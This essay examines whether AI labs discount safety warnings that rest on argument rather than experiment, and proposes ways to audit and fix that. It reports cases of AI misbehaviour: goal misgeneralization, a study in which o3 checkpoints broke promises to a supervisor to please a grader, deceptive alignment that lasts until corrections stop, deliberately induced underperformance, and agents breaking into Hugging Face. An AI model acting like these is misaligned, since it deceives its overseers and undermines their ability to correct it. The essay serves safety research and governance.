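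The July statement strongly supports this explanation. Amodei could order Anthropic to slow down, yet he signed a request for government help because he and the other signatories thought no company could safely slow down alone. But companies can still pause sometimes despite competition. OpenAI stopped some training after the Hugging Face attack without waiting for its rivals, and Pachocki said it would hold back further scaling on its own if necessary. A clear incident may change a company's incentives by increasing the downsides of continuing.

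While Pachocki was calling for caution, investors were putting large sums into startups that wanted to build self-improving AI, including $650 million into Recursive Superintelligence, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI top scientist urges ‘extreme caution’ with pace of AI*.

Secrecy agreements explain less about decisions inside a lab, because an employee who can't talk to a reporter can still talk to a manager, as Kokotajlo did. Secrecy mainly keeps outside experts from checking the concern and supporting it. It also hides cases in which managers listened, because a lab may not want to reveal the dangerous result that led it to change a plan. By 2026, employees seem to have become less afraid to speak, at least on this subject. Hundreds of OpenAI employees signed the July statement, and Hubinger kept his job after saying that his employer's technology might kill everyone.

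Some managers disagreed with the theorists. Around 2022, an OpenAI employee published an account of the company's views after Altman and Mira Murati reviewed a draft. The employee had the impression that OpenAI's leaders understood and agreed with the basic case for existential risk. But compared with many alignment researchers outside the company, they thought AI would advance more gradually, were more hopeful that experiments would solve alignment, and worried more about malicious users. Leaders with these views could have listened carefully to a theorist's warning and still rejected it. The employee thought OpenAI should do more alignment research, and expected its leaders to welcome talented people who wanted to start new projects.

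Others also reported that staff could get their concerns heard. The researcher who foresaw fewer promotions at OpenAI had still published on existential risk without interference. Coxon heard his Anthropic colleagues discuss the danger openly and call the next year or two "crunch time". Neel Nanda, a Google DeepMind researcher who had signed both the 2024 letter and the 2026 statement, was glad that the need for an option to slow down had become "consensus across labs".

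These people mostly described whether they could speak. They said less about whether anyone changed a plan as a result, and Kokotajlo said no one had. Among the public cases, the changes that took the most time and compute from a lab followed an attack on another company rather than an argument.

| Case | Concern | Speaker's role | Evidence offered | Response | Who says so |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
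| OpenAI's priorities, 2024–25 | Power-seeking; intelligence explosion | Some of the safety staff | Not public | Work continued, but practical risks got more attention | French-Owen, in *Reflections on OpenAI* |
| Kokotajlo, 2023–24 | AGI arriving soon at a company unprepared for it | Forecaster working on governance | Trends and reasoning | Altman agreed, but little changed | Kokotajlo |
| "A Right to Warn", 2024 | Staff unable to report risks that break no law | 13 current and former employees | Confidentiality agreements | OpenAI pointed to its hotline | The signatories and OpenAI; South China Morning Post |
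| "Pacing the Frontier", July 2026 | Automated research outrunning human control | More than 1,100 employees, including a chief executive and chief scientists | The companies' own expectations about automation | OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it | Both companies; thezvi and Nolan |
| Coxon, September 2026 | A race to self-improving superintelligence | Pretraining researcher | Colleagues' private fears; the summer's incidents | Hubinger agreed; Anthropic pointed to his clarification | Coxon and Hubinger; International Business Times and Scripps News |
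| Pachocki's essay, September 2026 | Self-improving AI that people can't reliably monitor | OpenAI's chief scientist | Unpublished results; weaker monitoring; the July attack | OpenAI kept working toward automated research | Pachocki and Kahn |
| Intelligence explosion paper, September 2026 | Years of AI progress compressed into months | 22 authors, including senior staff at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft | Estimates of r; automation figures; the July attack | Addressed to governments, not to a lab | Chan and colleagues |

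## Is it reasonable to trust experiment over argument in safety decisions?

A lab that changes its plans after an attack but not after an argument may be undervaluing its theorists, but it may also be following a sensible policy about evidence. Anthropic and OpenAI have both published reasons for relying mainly on experiments, and theorists have published reasons to think this policy could fail when it matters most.

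### The case for experiment

Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that scientists and engineers rarely make fast progress without close contact with what they study. There are too many possible AI systems, ways for them to fail and ways to prevent those failures for anyone to account for by reasoning alone. Someone who tries may worry for years about a problem that never arises while missing a large one that does. Experiments expose these mistakes. Anthropic still sees a place for theory, and thinks good experiments often improve it.

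Arguments are also easy to produce. In an afternoon, a clever person can think of a dozen ways for a future system to go wrong, and nobody can refute them by examining the system, because it doesn't exist yet. A lab that paused for each one would never train anything. If the lab asks for a demonstration instead, it can choose among the warnings without relying on who argues best. This can also help junior employees, who may win an argument with a chief scientist if they have a working demonstration.

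OpenAI takes a similar position. *How we think about safety and alignment* describes "learning from iterative deployment rather than just theoretical principles". Iterative deployment means releasing gradually more capable models and using what goes wrong with each to make the next safer. OpenAI once expected AGI to arrive in a single leap, in which case it could learn little from earlier systems. It therefore treated those systems with more caution than their abilities seemed to require, and in 2019 it held back its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. It now expects AGI to arrive in a series of steps, with each model providing evidence about the next.

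OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless case in which this method worked. ChatGPT's use of the word "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. Staff eventually traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. The reward tended to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or similar creatures. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins. OpenAI had applied the reward only to answers with the Nerdy instructions, but the habit had also spread to answers without them. The company retired the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward.

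A theorist might have predicted that a rewarded habit would spread, but not that it would involve goblins. People found the problem by reading the answers, and it did no harm while they looked for the cause. But GPT-5.5 had started training before they found the cause, and it showed the same habit. Learning from deployment works when people can see the failure and have time to try again.

The labs also have a stake in this method. In his note *Anthropic*, Andy Matuschak complains that the company's essay doesn't discuss the incentives of its founders, funders and employees, who all stand to gain from faster development. Anthropic argues that safety researchers need the most advanced models, which are also what the company sells, but it acknowledges that such research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology. Its argument could be right even though it suits the company, but readers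 have good reason to compare it with how theoretical predictions have turned out.

### A prediction that held up

In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) argued, without running experiments, that a neural network might learn to pursue a goal of its own, and that this goal would have to match the developers' goal only during training.

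In one of their examples, developers train an agent to navigate mazes by rewarding it for reaching a door, and every door is red. An agent that looks for doors and an agent that looks for red things get the same score in every training maze, so the reward can't favor one over the other. In a new maze with blue doors and other objects that are red, the second agent would still navigate skillfully, but it would go to a red object instead of a door.

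Researchers now call this goal misgeneralization. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, produced it in CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent starts on the left, avoids enemies and obstacles, and collects a coin. The only reward was 10 points for collecting the coin. They trained the agent for 200 million steps on 100,000 levels, always with the coin at the far right. When they put the coin in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles but generally ran past the coin to the end of the level.

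To test whether the agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level, the researchers made a wall it could pass through. The agent reached this wall 114 times and kept moving right every time. Placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels made the agent much more likely to pursue it. Shah, Varma and colleagues repeated the experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find them throughout the level.

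These results confirmed only part of the 2019 argument. Hubinger's team was mainly concerned with networks that search through possible plans, and Langosco and colleagues said their work did not show that this was happening. Hubinger's team had also claimed that such failures could occur, which is easier to confirm than a claim about how often they do. The theory did not predict which wrong goal an agent would learn. In another experiment, an agent trained to reach a yellow line usually chose a yellow gem over a red line, but the 2019 argument did not imply that color would matter more than shape.

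The idea later proved useful for language models. *Measuring Reward Hacking and Reasoning-Answer Decoupling Under Position-Confounded Optimization* (2026) trained a model on questions whose correct answer was always A, and the model learned to favor that position over the correct answer.

In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) from OpenAI and Apollo Research, which evaluates AI systems for dangerous behavior, looked for a related failure at production scale. They studied OpenAI's o3 model at several checkpoints in a training run that included no safety training. During such a run, an automated grader scores the model's answers. As in the red doors example, a model that does what its developers want looks exactly like one that does whatever the grader rewards, as long as the grader rewards the right things.

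To separate the two possibilities, they trained copies of each checkpoint on invented documents. One set described a grader that rewarded finishing the task at all costs and company leaders who wanted honesty. The other set reversed these preferences. Each copy then had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain file-editing tool, and could complete its coding task only by breaking the promise.

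| Checkpoint | Promises broken if the grader rewards completion | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint's honesty depended heavily on what the documents said about the grader. The team found a similar trend on harmless matters of style, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, where o3 increasingly followed the grader over users or OpenAI's leaders as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and European law, its behavior changed much less. This makes it less likely that the trend arose simply because later checkpoints had absorbed the documents better.

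The increase was clear on two of the four main coding tests and mixed on the others. The checkpoints had no safety training, so the experiment can't show how the released version of o3 behaves. But it found the kind of failure that Hubinger's team had worried about seven years earlier, in a model that a frontier lab was training for its own purposes.

### A disputed miss

Critics of theoretical work on AI risk often point to a different prediction. Early writers on the subject, many of them at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), told stories about machines that followed instructions too literally, with disastrous results. In one, by MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky, someone asks a device to get his mother out of a burning building, and it gets her out by blowing the building up.

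Matthew Barnett argued in a 2023 essay, "Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument", that MIRI's researchers had considered it very hard to specify human values in a form that a computer could use. GPT-4 could already tell good outcomes from bad ones about as well as an ordinary person, and Barnett thought this should have made MIRI more optimistic. People could now, he argued, get a usable description of human values from a machine that wasn't yet dangerous. He was careful not to accuse the researchers of believing that an advanced AI would fail to understand those values.

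Yudkowsky and others at MIRI replied that Barnett had misread them. They said they had always expected a very intelligent machine to know what people wanted, and thought the hard part was making it care. The title of a 2013 essay by MIRI's Rob Bensinger, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", supports this reply. But MIRI's writers had also worked hard to explain how complicated human values are and how hard it would be to write them down, so Barnett had some reason to count GPT-4 as good news.

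The news is better if a model's sound judgment can be used to train a more powerful system. But the o3 result suggests that a model trained on a grader's scores may learn to satisfy the grader instead of sharing its values, even if the grader judges outcomes well.

The dispute is hard to settle because the early writers mostly made their case in stories and general arguments, without saying what evidence would count against them. Barnett himself avoided this problem in 2019 by proposing a maze game in which an agent needs keys to open chests and gets a reward only for the chests. Langosco and colleagues built it. They trained an agent in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, then moved it to mazes with twice as many keys as chests. The agent went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, though half of them were useless. If it had ignored the extra keys, the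 prediction would have failed.

Two cases are far too few to estimate how often theorists are right. An estimate would also have to include forgotten predictions, which probably did worse than the ones people still cite.

### When failure comes too late to correct

The best-known argument against waiting for evidence is in Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). Engineers normally learn from failures, but if an AI system became able to overpower humanity and tried to, nobody would get a second attempt. Methods developed on systems too weak to do this would have to work the first time on one that could. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can't retrieve for repairs.

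Hubinger and colleagues had described how such a failure might stay hidden through what they called deceptive alignment. Suppose developers want a robot to go to corner A, but it has learned to want corner B. They run it five times and correct it only during the first two runs. If the robot goes to B on the first run, they will change its goal, and it will reach B only once. If it goes to A twice and then to B, it will reach B three times. A robot that understood the situation and cared about all five runs would therefore go to A until the corrections stopped.

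The argument against waiting depends on four claims:

- A system can behave well in training and testing for a reason that will later stop applying.
- Testers can't convincingly reproduce the later situation.
- Weaker systems won't give a clear enough warning.
- People won't be able to recover from the failure.

Experiments now support the claim that a model can behave well for a bad reason. An evaluator who had seen only the late o3 checkpoint that broke 9% of its promises might have thought it was fairly honest.

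There is also a mathematical reason why training may fail to remove the problem. Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, analyzed an idealized model that acts on one of several fixed policies. Policy i has probability wᵢ and earns an average training reward of rᵢ, so the model's overall average is J = Σ wᵢrᵢ. Training raises or lowers a score ηᵢ that determines how likely the policy is, at the rate

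dηᵢ/dt = wᵢ(rᵢ − J)

If two policies both earn the highest possible reward r, the difference between their scores changes at the rate (w₁ − w₂)(r − J). As long as J is below r, the policy that began with the higher probability pulls further ahead. The formula doesn't include how the policies would behave outside training, so if a deceptive policy had the higher probability at the start, training would favor it over an equally successful honest one.

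The claim that testers can't reproduce the later situation is partly true. Højmark and colleagues found cases where a model recognized a conflict between the grader and the user as a test, then sided with the user because it expected graders to reward that. They reduced this problem in their main experiment by training the information about the grader into the model instead of putting it in the prompt, so better experimental design can extend what people can test. But nobody can safely give a system a real chance to seize control of a country's power grid just to see what it does, and a simulated chance is good evidence only if the system can't tell it is simulated.

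So far, the evidence has gone most against the idea that weaker systems won't give a warning. The o3 model gradually became more sensitive to the grader, and researchers measured the change. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 revealed a serious problem while people could still shut them down. Both cases fit OpenAI's expectation that developers can learn about the next system from the current one.

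In *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, thezvi objects that progress can still include abrupt changes, after which the old precautions stop working. If capabilities are growing exponentially, a company that waits until it can see the effects will respond too late. He supports releasing models step by step for now, as long as companies also use the results to decide when to stop. Anthropic likewise says that larger models can change suddenly and unpredictably, and that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like the optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist. The early warnings of 2026 are encouraging, but a different failure could still come without warning.

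Whether people could recover from an AI failure depends on how much they rely on AI. Hubinger and colleagues, drawing on a scenario by Paul Christiano, thought people would probably recover from early failures, even catastrophic ones. But once automated systems ran much more of the world, they thought many of these systems might fail together and make recovery impossible. The claim that people could not recover is the hardest of the four to check, because an experiment that confirmed it would cause the disaster. Someone who expects other AI systems to help contain a failing one will find this claim less plausible than Yudkowsky and Soares do.

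If all four claims are true of some hazard, a lab that insists on seeing it before acting will act only after the accident. But anyone can claim that an imagined danger will appear only when it is too late, so that claim alone isn't enough to stop a project. A lab can reasonably ask the theorist which steps of the argument are testable now. Deceptive alignment, for example, requires a system that knows what its training rewards, has a goal that lasts beyond the next correction, and expects the corrections to end. Researchers can already study the first condition. In the o3 study's targeted tests, the checkpoints wrote about their graders in 30–32% of transcripts. The other two conditions need their own evidence, and an argument that passes several such tests deserves more weight than one that has passed none.

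OpenAI's stated position allows for relying on argument as well as experiment. The company says the best time to act is before a risk has fully materialized, and that lessons from earlier models are useful but not definitive for future ones.

### Turning a concern into an experiment

A concern becomes more precise when researchers have to build a test for it. Before Langosco and colleagues could claim that an agent was competently pursuing the wrong goal, they had to distinguish this from plain incompetence. They compared two explanations of the agent's path, τ. One treats it as an agent pursuing some goal, and the other as a device that follows fixed responses without one. Goal misgeneralization occurs when the agent earns a low reward in the new environment and, on average,

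p(τ | agent) > p(τ | device)

In a small grid world, one simulated agent went to the goal's old location, and another got lost after its starting point moved. The calculation gave a probability above 99.9% that the first was pursuing a goal, and only 6.7% for the second. Such calculations quickly become impractical in complicated environments, but they turned a vague phrase into something people could check.

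Researchers can also use experiments to compare remedies. *CoinRun* (2023) used the same game to test a training method meant to prevent the failure. The new agent kept learning, without reward, in levels where the coin was in a different place, and it learned the intended goal.

An experiment can also get people inside a lab to consider a concern. OpenAI staff helped write the o3 study, which depended on checkpoints the company had never released.

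But this evidence took years to produce. According to Langosco and colleagues, public discussion of related concerns goes back at least to 2016, five years before the CoinRun results and ten before the o3 study. Five years is about how long OpenAI took to go from GPT-3 to GPT-5. Somebody had to think of a suitable game and have the time to build it. The cost of chips doesn't explain the delay, because each CoinRun training run needed only about 30 hours on a single graphics processor.

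A simple experiment can also make a problem look too easy. A manager who knew only the CoinRun result might think that varying the training tasks was already a solution. Moving the coin in 2% of levels worked because an agent that pursued the coin then earned more reward than one that ran to the right. Varying the tasks may not help when a model has learned to please its grader, because the grader scores every task and a model that correctly predicts what the grader rewards will always do well. Højmark and colleagues therefore warn that broader training may not remove the behavior.

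Some hazards cannot be tested directly because no safe experiment can reproduce them, but researchers can build imitations. For example, Barzdukas and colleagues trained a small language model to answer multiple-choice questions as either "Alice" or "Bob". Alice answered questions labeled A correctly and refused those labeled B, while Bob did the reverse. When they then rewarded correct answers to the A questions only, the model became Alice almost every time. Its accuracy rose from 40% to 63% on A questions but fell from 40% to zero on B questions, although the questions were identical apart from the label.

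A more elaborate version used years as labels. Training on questions from 2025 improved the model's answers for that year, but it still underperformed on 2026 and 2027, and training on 2026 didn't help with 2027. A company could keep correcting such a model for one year's questions and still have it underperform on the next year's.

The researchers designed these failures, and they say that natural ones may look quite different. They showed that good results in training can accompany bad behavior elsewhere, but a skeptical manager can reply that the model failed because someone taught it to. A lab that accepts only natural failures will have plenty of evidence about goblins and very little about hazards that could do irreversible damage.

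### Theory with outside money

Institutions can fund both theory and experiment without deciding which deserves more trust. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with about £15 million for research. It invited proposals from fields such as computational complexity and game theory as well as experimental machine learning. Anthropic had little demand for Connectors on its own staff, but as one of the project's backers it helped pay for theory elsewhere.

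The work on goal misgeneralization had a similar history. MIRI supported the 2019 paper. University researchers did most of the CoinRun experiments, with some funding from the AI Safety Camp, a program for people entering the field, and Open Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization. OpenAI was involved in the later study of o3, which outsiders could not have done without its checkpoints.

Low standing inside the labs may push some theorists out, but they have other reasons to work elsewhere. A theorist who needs few chips gives up little by working at a university, where they can spend years on one problem. Every lab can use a published proof, so no single company has much reason to pay for it. An outside theorist owns no shares in the lab, so they can more easily conclude that it shouldn't build its next model, which partly addresses Matuschak's complaint about incentives.

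Working outside the labs also has disadvantages for theorists. They can't see the labs' unpublished results, so they may spend a year on an assumption that an employee already knows is false. They are also absent when managers decide whether to start a training run, so they depend on someone inside the lab to present their argument.

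## How can a lab find out whether it ignores warnings that rest on argument?

A lab can look for bias against theoretical warnings in records that outsiders never see, including refused requests for chips, promotion decisions and the minutes of safety meetings. No frontier lab appears to have published such an audit. The measures below are an original, untested proposal based on what is known about compute, promotion and how employees raise concerns.

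### Four things to measure

A lab could first sort requests for compute by the work they would support, such as improving a model or checking a theoretical argument, and compare how often managers approve each kind. It could also compare promotion rates, sorting employees by what they mainly produced over the past two years. Sorting them by title or degree wouldn't work, because these hide the difference between experiment and analysis.

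The lab could also record the backgrounds of the people who make safety decisions. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders recommends safeguards, senior leadership accepts or rejects the recommendations, and a board committee oversees the result. *All the lab's AI safety plans 2025 edition* lists three internal councils that may review Google DeepMind's response when a model reaches an alert threshold. An assessor would want to know how many members of these groups have recently worked mainly on analysis, and whether those members can vote or only advise.

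A lab could probably learn the most from a log of objections. Each entry would record the warning, the argument for it, the kind of work its author does, the reply, and any change of plan. An assessor would look for warnings that received no reply except a request for an experiment, then check whether anyone could have run that experiment safely. If engineers' untested warnings got reasoned answers while theorists' got only requests for experiments, the lab would have good evidence of a problem.

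No log can include warnings that people kept to themselves, so a lab could ask staff in an anonymous survey whether they held back a safety concern during the past year, and why.

### How the numbers could mislead

Suppose a lab finds that managers approved 65% of requests for compute from experimenters and 35% of those from theorists. It then asks independent reviewers to grade every proposal as strong or weak. These figures are invented:

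| Work | Grade | Requests | Approved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment | Strong | 150 | 120 | 80% |
| Experiment | Weak | 50 | 10 | 20% |
| Analysis | Strong | 10 | 8 | 80% |
| Analysis | Weak | 30 | 6 | 20% |

Managers treated proposals of the same quality alike. Theorists got fewer approvals because three quarters of their proposals were weak, compared with a quarter of the experimenters'.

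Equal approval rates can mislead too. If the theorists expect to be turned down, they may submit only their 40 best proposals, all of them strong. Managers approve 26 of these, or 65%, which matches the experimenters' overall rate. But managers approved 80% of the experimenters' strong proposals.

Both conclusions depend on the grades. Reviewers who think little of theory may grade a good theoretical proposal as weak, and the table would then not show the bias. Removing authors' names wouldn't fix this, since reviewers could still see what kind of work it was. The lab would need reviewers from both groups, and should doubt the grades if the two groups disagreed.

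The lab could show some reviewers a warning from the log of objections with its author's name and role, and show others the same warning without them. If seeing the name and role made reviewers take warnings from famous engineers more seriously and warnings from theorists less seriously, the author's standing would be affecting their judgment. This only works if reviewers can't guess the author, which may be hard to ensure on a small team.

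Promotions would be hard to interpret because few theorists work at any one lab. If a lab has eight, and each has a 10% chance of promotion in a given year, the chance that it promotes none of them is 0.9⁸, or 43%. An assessor would need several years of data to detect a bias unless it was extreme.

### Channels for raising concerns

An employee who can't persuade a manager may be able to raise the concern with someone else. Under OpenAI's Raising Concerns Policy (2026), staff can take any good-faith concern about harm from its models to the compliance team, anonymously or by name. "Emerging risk from new model capabilities" is one of the policy's examples, so a theorist doesn't need to show that anyone has broken a rule.

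But OpenAI handles safety concerns differently from misconduct. For misconduct, it gathers documents, interviews people, and aims to give an update within 30 days. For a safety concern, the compliance team and subject experts check whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. They may pass the concern to senior leaders or the board's safety committee. OpenAI says this review is not a formal investigation, and sets no deadline for it.

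This check would have caught one of the failures before the Challenger launch, when the officials with final authority never heard about the engineers' objections. It might miss a case in which the right manager heard an argument but gave it too little weight because it came from a theorist. That manager had all the information, so the reviewers could conclude that nothing had gone wrong.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) describes OpenAI's policy as the most comprehensive that any frontier lab has published. But AIWI, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers at AI companies, found no way to appeal and no plan to measure whether the system works. It also couldn't tell whether the subject experts who review concerns come from outside the company. A second review adds little if they are the colleagues who rejected the argument the first time.

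Anthropic has three main channels for safety concerns, with confidentiality protections, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025). AIWI reports that Anthropic has also published a policy on breaches of its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing severe risks. A theorist may have trouble using the policy on breaches, because a plan can follow every rule and still be dangerous.

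According to AIWI, California's SB 53, now called the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, requires developers to offer an anonymous reporting channel, send monthly updates to people who use it, and report on its use to officers and directors every quarter. AIWI found no explicit commitment to the monthly updates or quarterly reports in OpenAI's policy, though the company may provide them anyway. The law's protections are for "covered employees" responsible for addressing critical safety risks. This could leave out a theorist on an ordinary research team, but AIWI thinks OpenAI applies the protections to all its staff.

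OpenAI also tells employees that they may report "potentially catastrophic safety issues" to California's attorney general without informing the company. This partly addresses a complaint in the 2024 "Right to Warn" letter, that whistleblower laws mainly covered illegal acts. But an official who receives an argument about a future model still has to judge whether the argument is sound.

Reporting through an internal channel may also be risky. AIWI cites research that found that people who reported internally made up over 90% of corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. Most people try internal reporting first, so this doesn't prove that it is more dangerous than going to a regulator. According to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, three quarters of those who received awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission's whistleblower program had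 first raised the matter inside their organization.

### An independent technical authority

After the loss of Columbia, investigators recommended that NASA give control of the shuttle's technical requirements to an authority with no responsibility for schedule or cost. Only this authority would grant exceptions, and headquarters would fund it directly. NASA created one under its chief engineer. The idea was that someone whose budget and career don't depend on a launch is freer to listen to an objection that would delay it.

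Under the new arrangement, NASA's leaders could still overrule technical objections. In June 2006, the chief engineer and the chief safety officer both recommended against launching the shuttle Discovery, because foam might break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, decided to launch anyway. The two officials did not appeal, partly because the crew could have sheltered on the International Space Station if foam had damaged the shuttle. The crew returned safely, though one safe flight doesn't show that Griffin was right. The objection had at least reached the person with final authority, and he knew who had made it.

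OpenAI's safety staff seem to have become less independent. In *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*, aidatumpoint reported in July 2026 that the company had put them under a vice president of research and safety, who reports to the chief research officer, the executive also responsible for producing new models. The arrangement could give safety staff earlier access to research plans, but every delay they cause makes it harder for the chief research officer to deliver those models.

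*On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* proposes requiring four groups to approve risky decisions. It argues that such a rule would have prevented the Challenger launch, because the engineers could advise but had no veto. But that would have depended on who held the veto. Thiokol already had something close to one, since NASA's George Hardy had said he would not launch against its advice, but the company's managers gave it up. The rule might have worked if the engineer Roger Boisjoly had held the veto.

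A veto may also change who gets the job. Executives willing to appoint a stubborn theorist as an adviser might choose someone more accommodating if the adviser could stop a training run. And a group of experimenters with a veto could be completely independent of the schedule and still refuse to act on a warning without a demonstration.

### A written answer to every serious objection

A manager who has to answer an objection in writing must say which step of the argument is wrong or why the risk is acceptable. "We need more evidence" would count as an answer only if the manager named the evidence and someone could safely get it. The person who raised the objection could then correct any misunderstanding, and others could check the reply later.

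The U.S. State Department has had a similar rule since 1971. Diplomats can send a dissent to the department's policy planning staff, who are supposed to give a substantive reply. In 2016, 51 officials sent a dissent arguing for military strikes against the Syrian government, but the policy did not change. Requiring a reply ensures that somebody reads the argument, but that person may have already made up their mind.

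Managers might answer warnings with polite paragraphs that would fit any objection, or lawyers might advise them to write as little as possible in case of a lawsuit. The lab could reduce the first problem by letting whoever wrote the warning mark a reply as unresponsive, and by sending a sample of those exchanges to outside reviewers.

OpenAI has adopted part of this idea. Under its *Frontier Governance Framework*, it writes down why it considers a model's remaining risks acceptable and what foreseeable conditions could make that reasoning fail. A theorist can criticize a written justification much more easily than an unspoken assumption, but the framework doesn't require OpenAI to respond to the criticism.

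### Evaluators inside the lab

Some people think they can do more from outside a lab. Beth Barnes told TIME (*Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*) that she had been one of OpenAI's most openly critical employees and was not very good at "navigating political things". She left in 2022 and founded METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous abilities. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let independent evaluators work inside their companies with the same access as employees.

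An embedded evaluator doesn't depend on the lab for promotion, so they may take seriously an argument that the lab's managers have dismissed. They can also help the theorist who made the argument, because a warning may get more attention when a respected outsider repeats it. In a pilot at OpenAI that summer, METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, found flaws in the company's system for monitoring its agents, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The pilot showed that the two groups can find technical faults, but it did not test how OpenAI treats arguments.

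CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that in October Anthropic gave six METR employees office space and about the same access as its own risk assessment teams, except for customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can publicly question, but it can't veto METR's findings. Other evaluators have less access, and those on the lowest of three tiers need permission to publish.

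OpenAI signed agreements with four organizations in November. Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will assess, among other things, whether training rewarded models for undermining their developers and whether the models' reasoning would reveal such plans. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thezvi welcomed the program but argued that it fell short of the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised.

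Under its terms, Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If a theorist said that managers had dismissed a warning without answering it, Apollo might be able to report only that OpenAI had declined to confirm something. If Apollo could see a log of objections, it could use the log to check the theorist's account.

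Employees must also feel free to talk. In October, OpenAI fired three people, saying they had broken its rules on sensitive information. According to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026), two of them believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and one said former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed their account. Outsiders can't tell who is right, but the dispute could still make people more cautious.

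Labs still choose and sometimes pay their evaluators. Anthropic's first evaluator was Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* points out that Anthropic is funding the work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators has argued that an evaluator should have no other significant business with the lab. Evaluators may also share the lab's preference for experiments, since most of them test models.

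### How a safety case shifts the burden of proof

The night before the Challenger launch, Thiokol's engineers had to prove that flying was unsafe. A safety case instead requires the people who want to proceed to show that their plan is safe enough. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the method to older safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that AI developers use it to explain why a system is safe enough to build or release.

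OpenAI wrote in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 28, 2026) that it should require structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star", because new abilities make AI harder to analyze than aircraft or nuclear plants. The Indian Express noted in *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* that the guidelines cover training but not the use of finished models. By November, OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage of development or release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026).

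In the earlier example of the theorist who reviews a lab's plans, a warning meant a 13.6% chance of a serious hazard. A manager who underrated the theorist put the chance at 5.9%, below the 10% at which a delay was worthwhile. Suppose instead that a plan can proceed only if its developers show that the chance is below 1%. Both estimates are far above this limit, so the developers have to produce more evidence no matter who gave the warning.

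Prestige still affects how much evidence is enough. To lower the probability that the plan is hazardous from 13.6% to 1%, the developers need evidence about 16 times as likely to appear if the plan is safe as if it is hazardous. A judge who discounts the theorist starts from 5.9%, needs evidence only about six times as likely, and will therefore be satisfied too soon.

OpenAI already shifts the burden of proof in one respect, because it has treated models as having crossed a danger threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. A theorist can therefore affect the decision by showing that a test would miss a dangerous ability, without demonstrating the ability itself.

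### Who writes the case, and who judges it?

OpenAI wants several senior managers to review each safety case, and any of them could veto the training run. They include the research lead or vice president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*. The company would also hold the executives in charge of a run accountable for its safety case in their performance reviews. This gives them a reason to take the case seriously, but also to want one that looks complete.

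If all the judges made their names by training models, they may examine the test results closely and pass over gaps between the results and the conclusion. Suppose a case lists n hazards and gives each a probability. The total risk is then at most

p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ + u

where u is the chance of harm from something not on the list. Experiments can reduce the probabilities of the listed hazards. To judge u, someone has to think about what the list left out, which is a theorist's job. thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, had a similar worry about OpenAI's reliance on lists. He would also give a veto to the board and to ordinary technical staff, so that one level of management doesn't hold all the power.

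OpenAI's guidelines include a place for dissents in the form of pre-mortems, in which people imagine that a project has failed and explain how it happened. Theorists can dissent this way because nobody expects experimental proof of an imagined failure. Their dissents would carry more weight if the team had to answer them in the case itself and if at least one judge were chosen for skill at finding bad arguments.

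### What the remedies cost

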